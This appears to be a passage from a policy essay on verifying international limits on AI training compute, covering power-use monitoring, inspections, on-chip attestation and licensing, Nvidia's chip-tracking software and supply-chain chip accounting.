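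With more access, the limit on hidden computing fell to 5.9 percent of capacity. To reach this limit, the verifier had to be able, among other things, to re-run the declared work and measure its energy use. Even 5.9 percent is a lot at a large site. If the figure held at Omaha, that share of capacity could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about five days.

The pattern of power use may be more informative than the total. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for finding this rhythm in simulated readings for a whole facility. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using only two readings a second.

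An operator could disguise the rhythm of training by making some steps much longer than others. The strongest version of this disguise hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale experiments, it also raised the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. These results are encouraging, but none of the power readings came from a real data center. Other work with the same rhythm would also trigger a detection.

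Two other tests in 2026 used a real chip, Nvidia's H200, with a probe clamped around its power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. A classifier distinguished training, use of a finished model and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. When they disguised training in four ways, the classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the model updates.

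In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 24, 2026), Kimpson reversed the approach by recording what permitted work looks like on the chip and raising an alarm at anything else, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

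The low false-alarm rate comes from a test of a single small model, in which the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would need to combine the readings or watch only a sample of chips.

The monitor also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson used 28 minutes of recordings to set its alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings was enough to make the monitor miss one form of hidden training, without causing any alarms that might have revealed the fault. He concludes that the verifier has to be present when the recordings are made and then test the monitor with known examples of training.

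To take these measurements, someone has to clamp the probe to a cable inside the operator's server. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that this requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Both H200 papers say that an outsider can take the measurements without the operator's cooperation, but this is true only of the operator's software, which the probe bypasses.

### Inspectors, cameras and guards

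The simplest methods need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers to count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. The host would have to admit the inspectors to the server halls and keep the cameras running, much as Iran did at its enrichment plants. Neither the count nor the cameras would show what the chips are calculating.

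More advanced methods also rely on people at the site. Cankaya's June 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes combining network taps with random checks in a sealed-off room. The system would require continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, who enters the data center, and which devices they touch. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors would randomly check the monitoring equipment. A host might accept all this as less intrusive than letting foreigners read its code, but it would still have foreign equipment, and perhaps foreign guards, in its data centers for years.

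### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify large-scale computing on its own once fully developed:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | What the host must permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips keep a record of their work | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers | Chips with these features, left in working order |
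| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Devices on its cables and checks that nobody has bypassed them |
| Analog sensors | Compare power use with the declared work, parts of which a trusted cluster re-runs | Probably needs separate trusted clusters | Sensors in the data center and access to stored records |
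| Whistleblower programs | Give staff a way to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Safe contact between staff and the verifier |
| Interviews | Reveal inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully | Access to its staff |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence from informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Nothing |

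The layers are largely independent, so a flaw in the network taps wouldn't necessarily affect the power sensors. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. But independence doesn't help if the host withdraws, because a government that expels the verifiers can end the network taps, the sensor readings and the interviews on the same day. Detecting violations would then depend mainly on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers willing to report without protection.

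### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their plan would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a separate data center that both sides have checked, where confidential records could be examined.

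Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, though they also say the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research. One design, a secure processor that sits next to each AI chip, might take less than two years to develop and test and could then be added to existing chips.

All three reports say that the technical methods aren't ready, and they disagree mostly about how much the host will allow in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even this. A working system could be ready much sooner if the host let inspectors see everything than if it insisted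 on keeping its secrets, but rival governments seem more likely to insist on secrecy.

### Protecting the host's secrets

A frontier model can be very expensive to train, yet anyone who copies its weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, can run it. Data centers also hold customers' messages and the developer's methods, and some may do military work. A host has good reason to fear that an inspection system would help a rival steal the weights or other secrets. In the nuclear case, Iran and the IAEA had a dispute over a few pages about the inside of one plant.

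Under New START, inspectors counted warheads that were kept under covers. This is a modest precedent for the methods AI researchers have proposed to answer an agreed question without revealing anything else.

The verification system would release only a result in a format agreed beforehand, such as "matches the declaration" or "doesn't match". The 3,200 checks in Cankaya and colleagues' example would produce 3,200 yes-or-no answers, which fit in 400 bytes. A large model can take up 200 gigabytes, so nobody could smuggle its weights out in the answers. But the answers could still confirm that a site was doing what its operator had declared, which a military customer might prefer to keep secret.

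Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a small version of this, a system that ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization. The partners were all willing, so the demonstration didn't test whether the method would withstand a hostile government.

**Jointly trusted equipment.** Some AI chips offer confidential computing, which isolates a calculation from the rest of the machine and certifies which code is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Nvidia documents this feature for its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI vendors examined offers the feature through an API. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. A government would also have to trust the chip's maker, and neither the United States nor China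 is likely to trust a security chip from the other.

Cankaya and colleagues try to design a system that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Each side would rely on its own processors and check the other's results, and the only shared parts would be simple optical components that both could inspect. This looks more plausible than asking rivals to trust the same chip, but it is still only a design.

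Re-running a segment requires the model and data, so they have to go into a cluster the verifier trusts. Such isolated clusters, too, are still designs. Cankaya's system would put the cluster inside the monitored facility, with no outside network connection, and confidential data would never leave the site. Harack and colleagues also consider putting their jointly checked data center on neutral territory. A neutral site would be harder for the host to tamper with, but the host would have to send its secrets abroad. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls moving confidential information into such facilities a key challenge.

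The proposals address model theft better than they address military secrecy. Hashes and yes-or-no answers may protect a company's weights, but guards and cameras would still show who comes and goes at a military data center. If the host exempts those sites, it could carry out a forbidden run there.

### When the host ends access

These methods apply only to chips that the verifier knows about. They could prevent a state from using its largest facilities to cheat, which would be a considerable achievement, but the verifier would still need searches and supply records to find any other chips.

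The host can also end the monitoring by disconnecting the taps and sending the inspectors home. The verifier will know this at once, but it won't know what the chips do next. Its last chip count will become less reliable as new chips arrive and old ones move.

The verifier would also lose much of its ability to check past calculations. It would still have the hashes, but it couldn't use them to check a calculation without the original models and data, which the operator would keep. The IAEA had the same problem with the camera recordings that Iran kept. If the host later readmitted the verifier and produced its files, the verifier could use the hashes to confirm that the files hadn't been altered, but only for the period before the taps stopped working.

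The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, which would be far too slow here because a site like Omaha could finish a forbidden run in less than a day.

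## Do on-chip mechanisms keep working after the host stops cooperating?

A host can unplug a network tap in minutes, but it would have more trouble removing a function built into the chips, because the attempt might ruin them. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that report on their own use or limit it. The hardest test for any such mechanism is a government that keeps the chips, cuts them off from outside networks and refuses inspectors.

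### Signed reports

Remote attestation lets a distant computer, the verifier, check a chip's identity and condition. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and records the matching public key. To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip adds details such as the version of its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it), signs the message with its secret key and returns it. The verifier checks the signature with the public key. The random number shows that the report is new, since nobody could have signed a report containing that number in advance.

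*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending these reports to the computing itself. Each chip would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how many operations produced them. Another processor could add up the receipts for a finished model and sign a statement that training took fewer than, say, $10^{24}$ FLOP, without revealing the exact total. An operator could also use the receipts to account for its compute use.

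A host can stop the reports by disconnecting a cable, and the chips will keep computing. But anyone with the public key can still check the reports already delivered, without needing the operator's files.

If the host reconnected the chips a year later, they might even provide evidence of how they were used while disconnected. Petrie and colleagues envisage a signed statement that all of a chip's use up to a given moment followed certain rules. But the host would have to allow this and might refuse, as Iran did with its camera recordings.

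### Location checks

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply *t* milliseconds later. The signal has traveled both ways, so the chip's distance in kilometers is at most

$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2}$$

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay. (Radio signals travel about half as fast again as light in fiber, so a verifier who wanted a strict limit would allow 1,500 kilometers.)

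Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is a little over 300 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply over fiber to a server in Singapore would take at least 3 milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection. An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is, but can make it look closer only if the operator has extracted the signing key.

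Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. However, Petrie and colleagues say the method usually shows only which country a chip is in. That may be enough to catch smugglers, but a treaty would also have to cover chips that the host moves from a declared data center to a hidden one 50 kilometers away. The move would change the round-trip time by only about half a millisecond. A landmark next to the declared site could detect it, but the host could switch the landmark off because it would be on the host's territory.

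When the host cuts the network, the verifier learns which chips have stopped responding but not why. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a "missing chips problem", in which a government says that some chips were lost when it has moved them to a secret site. A company that wants to buy more chips has a reason to explain why its old ones stopped responding, but a government that has just left a treaty may not bother to explain.

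### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing limits how long a chip can run without new permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out a simple version of the idea, which he credits to reports from the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation. A license is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains the ID of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip uses it as follows:

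1. At startup, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version is not too old.
2. It looks for a license that matches its ID, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any license it has used before.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number so that nobody can use the license again, and starts work.
4. It counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero, it stops until it has another license.

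The owner can load licenses by hand, so licensing works even on chips with no network connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a milder version in which a chip without a license keeps running at reduced capacity.

A regulator could instead send a chip a signal to stop, but the owner could block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that withholding a license is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. If the host cuts the network and expels the inspectors, the chips still stop working when their licenses expire. By contrast, the seals and cameras in Iran could not stop centrifuges when the inspectors left.

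In 2024, Petrie thought that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the most important security features. Petrie cites the Center for a New American Security's estimate that a sturdier version in new hardware would take two to four years.

### How long a host could run on its last license

Petrie's sample license allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for an H100, it would last

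$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^9} \approx 588{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or just under a week. If a host withdraws just after loading new licenses, it can use its chips for that long without supervision. The table shows how many FLOP it could perform in that time, again assuming that each H100 reaches $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second:

| Length of license | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
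|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 7 days | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 30 days | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 90 days | $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ |

If a treaty prohibited runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, weekly licenses would stop a host with 10,000 chips before it exceeded the limit, but not one with 100,000. Under the strictest draft limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, licenses would have to expire in less than seven hours to stop a host with 100,000 chips.

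The host could also save up licenses. Twelve unused weekly licenses per chip would add almost three months of use. Petrie's sample license has no expiry date, so a host could keep them for years. He suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after a chip has attested that it used the old ones.

Very short licenses also have a technical drawback. One secure way to record used serial numbers is in memory that the chip can write only once, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of such bits to spare. If each license used one bit, 100 bits would cover less than two years of weekly licenses. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random request each time it starts and wait for a signed answer. This would avoid keeping a record but require more frequent contact with the regulator.

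A host has legitimate reasons to want a reserve of licenses, which would keep its chips running if the regulator's server failed or another government threatened to withhold new ones. But each week added to the reserve also gives the host another week in which it could compute without supervision.

### A supervised chip in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues' main proposal is more flexible than a license. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could sign reports, demand licenses or enforce rules. For example, it could block a training run that went over a limit unless the model had passed certain tests.

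The guarantee processor might also require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. The designers want this so that they can fix flaws and change the rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these devices as conceptual. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider retrofits and firmware changes as well as new hardware. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor. It might also rely on locks, seals and security cameras instead of a sealed enclosure, but a host that withdrew could switch off the cameras.

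If the host withdraws, the outcome depends on how the device is set up:

| Mechanism | What the verifier still receives | What the chips can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | Nothing new, but old reports remain valid | Everything |
| Location checks | Nothing | Everything |
| Location checks that lock the chip | Nothing | Little or nothing, once no trusted landmark answers |
| Offline licensing | Nothing | Everything until the licenses run out, then little or nothing |
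| Guarantee processor with permanent rules | Nothing | Whatever the rules allow |
| Guarantee processor with expiring updates | Nothing | Whatever the rules allow until the update expires, then little or nothing |

Permanent rules would disturb the host least. Its chips could keep serving hospitals and banks but could not carry out a forbidden training run. But the rules would cover only what the guarantee processor can recognize. It can't distinguish someone looking for a software flaw to fix from someone looking for one to exploit. It also can't control what happens to a model after the operator copies it to ordinary chips and trains it further.

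A lock that disables a chip when its license expires prevents violations, but it doesn't show the verifier that it worked. Locked chips use little power, so a large site should cool after its last licenses expire, and satellite thermal images might show the change. If a 100-megawatt data center were still hot months later, the host would probably have broken the locks or brought in other chips.

### Could the locks withstand a state?

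After a withdrawal, the host would have the chips and its own laboratories, with no inspectors to interrupt it. Attackers with physical access have defeated some protections on existing chips, so the designers have reason to be cautious.

Petrie admits that licensing by firmware alone is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that an attack might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This argument applies better to smugglers than to a government, which would need to unlock only about 1,000 H100s for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a technical team needed a day for each chip, 20 teams would finish in 50 days. The one-day figure is only illustrative, but it shows that a lock may have to withstand weeks of expert work per chip to delay a determined state for long.

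A software flaw could be worse, because an attack that worked on one chip might work on all of them. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single faulty firmware release indefinitely on chips they had not updated since. The manufacturer would normally release a fix, but a host that had withdrawn would have no reason to install it.

Petrie and colleagues set a higher standard, an enclosure that resists even "highly-motivated nation states". If its sensors detected tampering, it would erase the chip's signing key. Erasing the key would prevent false reports, but a host that has stopped reporting doesn't need the key. They also offer the option of destroying the AI chip, which would matter more after a host withdraws.

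They are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security and that very strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Aarne and Petrie add that nobody could entirely trust the enclosures without supervision, so inspectors would probably still have to visit. Those visits would end when the host withdrew, leaving the enclosures unsupervised just when the other parties depend on them most. On present evidence, a fail-closed chip seems more likely to delay a powerful state than to stop it permanently.

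The number of chips an attacker has to unlock depends on the attacker's goal. Aarne and Petrie note that a forbidden training run would require many compromised devices, while one might be enough to copy out a powerful model.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

The tracking that exists in 2026 is much simpler than these proposals. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, uses a program on the customer's server to collect data about the chips and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system estimates location from server data and signal delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence offers signed attestation for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin,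 but not for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The software was voluntary at first, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that this limited its use against smugglers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person.

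The system already covers more than 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement. It has also not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Fleet Intelligence would not keep working if the host stopped cooperating, because an operator could delete the software and keep using its chips. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia says the software only reads data, contains no kill switch or backdoor, and cannot change how a chip behaves. Nvidia could then refuse to sell the operator more chips, but that would not affect the ones the operator already had.

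The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require tracking by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it by the end of March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to keep it in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress still had to pass the package.

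The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Neither Eastland nor The Standard mentions a requirement that diverted chips stop working. If the act becomes law in this form, Washington will learn more about where exported chips go but will not gain a way to switch them off.

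An industry group that includes Nvidia argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia is imposing tracking on some of its customers.

### A switch in another country's hands

Even the possibility of such controls has caused a diplomatic dispute. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in advanced chips.

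Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The company argued that such features would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit, and that no secret backdoor is good.

Both governments could know about licensing from the start, and Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to inspection. But openness doesn't remove Nvidia's security concern. If somebody stole the regulator's signing key, chip owners could forge licenses, and a fault in the licensing system could stop legitimate work in many countries at once.

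Openness also doesn't settle who controls the licenses. If the host can unlock the chips when it withdraws, the mechanism is no longer useful to the other parties. If the other parties can shut the chips down, they have power over the host's hospitals, companies and perhaps its armed forces, and could use that power in a dispute unrelated to AI. China objected to remote controls that Nvidia said its chips did not have. It would probably object more strongly to real ones, and might prefer weaker chips of its own.

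Petrie's answer is that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude. A government that has to choose between licensed chips and none may accept the license. This works only as long as the government has no good alternative supplier.

### Sharing control

Several governments could share the power to issue licenses. Petrie suggests that each license might need signatures from, for example, two-thirds of the approved regulators. If *n* states hold keys and a license needs *k* signatures, then

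$$n - k + 1$$

states have to refuse in order to stop a chip. Suppose there are five states and the host is one of them:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Consequence for a host that withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | It can license its own chips forever |
| 2 | 4 | One ally can keep its chips running |
| 3 | 3 | It needs two allies |
| 5 | 1 | Any other state can stop its chips |

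No row gives the host complete security and also gives the other states a reliable way to stop its chips. The middle rows may be acceptable if the host has friends among the signatories but can't count on all of them. A country with no key would have the least protection.

Joint licenses would also offer little protection if one country's manufacturer could change the firmware alone. Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme therefore requires every major state or bloc in the agreement to sign any change to the rules. Fewer signatures, perhaps only one, would be enough to extend the existing rules. This arrangement looks like the most promising compromise if a host withdraws. The host could extend the old rules on its own chips and keep its economy running, while the chips went on blocking forbidden training runs. But the other states could no longer tighten the limits as developers learned to train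 dangerous models with less computing. The host might also sign extensions secretly while everyone else moved to stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie see no complete solution to this yet.

Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The blocs could also each build an enclosure, one inside the other, or each build the enclosures for its rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie hope to keep the extra cost small, with duplication raising it from perhaps 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. A duplicated design works best with two blocs, and nobody has built one.

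### When one side breaks the lock

Binding rules create a danger that simple reporting does not. If one state secretly found a way to unlock its chips, it could train whatever it liked while its rivals' chips still enforced the treaty. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe in a race and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, neither state gains by cheating as long as

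$$U \times (1 - p) \times w < 1$$

With *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 percent, *w* has to stay below about 74 percent for the agreement to hold. If both sides could respond as soon as reports stopped, *w* might be close to 50 percent, which is low enough. If the cheat's rivals first had to free their own chips, *w* could rise to 90 percent, and cheating would be worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on *U*, which nobody can measure. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, *w* has to stay below 56 percent, so even a modest head start could make cheating worthwhile.

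Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reports alone would probably be more stable than one that restricts what the chips can do. The exception would be if a very short period of unrestricted use could give one side a decisive advantage, perhaps within hours, but they don't find this plausible at present. Their argument therefore supports using mechanisms that stop working when the host disconnects them. The end of the reports would immediately warn the other states, which would be free to use their own chips in response.

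## Can cooperation from chip makers replace cooperation from the host?

A host that leaves an agreement can disconnect its chips from every verifier, but it can't erase the manufacturers' records of what they sold. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. If those companies kept a complete record of every chip and shared it, other states could roughly estimate how much computing capacity a host had bought, whether or not the host agreed.

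### From lithography to the server rack

Lithography machines project a circuit design onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A chip factory, or fab, turns each wafer into dozens of processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

An AI processor also needs a lot of memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. TSMC then mounts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called CoWoS packaging. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A server manufacturer then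 builds the packaged chips into servers and delivers them to the buyer.

| Step | Who does it | What a verifier could learn there |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML alone | Which factories can make the most advanced chips |
| Processors | TSMC, for almost all advanced ones | Little without further records, because most of these wafers don't become AI chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | A maximum for the number of AI chips |
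| Packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | The number of finished AI chips |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Where each chip went next |

Packaging looks like the best stage at which to count AI chips. By late 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were taking 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's CoWoS output, and they consumed nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of that year. But they used only about 11 percent of the most advanced wafers, so a verifier who counted wafers would mostly be counting chips for phones, personal computers and other products.

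The memory makers' records would provide a check on the packaging records. If each chip needs eight HBM stacks and TSMC received eight million, TSMC should have packaged about a million chips and would have to explain a much lower figure.

These steps are chokepoints because customers the suppliers turn away can't easily go elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. In May 2026 all three HBM makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. But many companies can assemble servers, and several of the largest known losses of chips happened at that stage or later.

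### Balancing the books

A verifier could keep accounts for chips much as the IAEA does for uranium:

$$U = P - V - L - R$$

Here *P* is the number of chips produced, *V* the number at verified locations, *L* the number documented as lost and *R* the number that owners have retired and destroyed. The remainder, *U*, is the unexplained stock, which includes hidden chips as well as chips in warehouses, in transit or with owners nobody has asked.

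Koopmanschap and Barten apply a simpler version to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. They subtract the 15.7 million with known large owners, which leaves 4.5 million. Of these, they count 1.12 million as Chinese. The remaining 3.36 million have other owners, some of them identified but fairly small and some unknown.

Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but their figures must be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The same page puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, which fits the 1.12 million figure.

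One of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, while some chips in China count as much less than one. A verifier would need serial numbers to track the chips and H100-equivalents to judge how much computing they could do.

The 20.2 million figure is also out of date, because it describes the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025. If the total stock grew 2.5 times in 2026, it would be about 50 million by the end of the year.

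Epoch AI did not design its accounts to detect hidden chips, and they fall short of the full calculation in several ways. *AI Chip Owners* lists who owns chips but not which country they are in. It mostly counts a chip as sold when the vendor delivers it to the immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and it leaves out unsold inventory. *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

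Chip makers could do far better, because they know what they shipped. Customs records would not adequately replace their sales records. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds that reported imports and domestic output together account for only about half of American consumption of chips of all kinds.

Even very good books would leave a lot unexplained. The table applies small errors to the 20.2 million and assumes, as before, that an H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in practice:

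| Error in the balance | H100-equivalents | Time for $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 143 days |
| 1% | 202,000 | 14 days |
| 10% | 2,020,000 | 34 hours |

An error of 1 percent is about as large as Google's whole Omaha site, or as Colossus 1 in February 2025, when it was the world's largest AI data center according to Epoch AI. On a stock of 50 million, a 1 percent error would be half a million.

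The 202,000 unexplained chips could be spread across a thousand university laboratories, so the gap is not evidence of a secret cluster of that size. But the verifier could not rule a cluster out, and someone could break the strictest draft agreement within a year with about 80 H100s. To rule that out by accounting alone, the verifier would have to account for chips to within four in a million. Accounting can probably rule out a hidden stock large enough for a giant data center, but not one that would fit in a container.

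### New chips and old ones

A chain of custody would start at the packaging plant, where TSMC would register each chip's identity. The server manufacturer would report which chips it put in which server, and the buyer would report where it installed them. The owner would need permission for any later transfer and would have to destroy worn-out chips in front of a witness. Koopmanschap and Barten would also have governments refuse transfers of chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside the system and halt production at any fab they could not track.

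They expect these measures to be enough today because, in the worst case, governments could stop production at the handful of plants involved. They are judging only technical feasibility, so they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. They also do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Producers can keep the first part of this record without the host's cooperation. The last part, which shows that a chip arrived at its data center and is still there, depends on inspectors or on location checks that the host could disconnect. If the host withdrew, the verifier would have a list of deliveries but no proof of where the chips were afterward. If producers stopped deliveries at the same time, the list would set an upper limit on the host's legally acquired stock, and that limit would remain valid for years. The IAEA has no such figure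 for Iran's centrifuges because Iran made them itself.

Nobody registered most existing chips in this way, so governments would have to find them or persuade their owners to declare them. Scher and Thiergart recommend locating each chip once, through declarations and inspections, and then monitoring it continuously. Sales records make false declarations riskier. If Nvidia's books show that a company bought 50,000 chips and it declares 40,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 10,000, although the company may have a receipt showing that it resold them.

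Existing chips will make up a smaller share of the total if production keeps growing. If producers began registering every new chip and the total stock grew 2.5-fold each year, unregistered chips would make up 40 percent of the stock after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three. But the number of unregistered chips would fall only as they wore out, which takes several years. A treaty that capped production would also stop the growth that reduces their share. And since developers need less and less computing for a given result, old chips could remain dangerous even as their share shrank.

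### Smuggled chips

American export controls already give chip makers a reason to track their products, and they show how a balance can fail in practice. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment at its data centers, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The balance is

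$$136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

Most of the missing chips seem to be from the recent Blackwell generation, so Epoch counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. It isn't clear that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. But although Nvidia knew exactly what it had sold and had access to the buyer's sites, more than a third of the chips were still unaccounted for.

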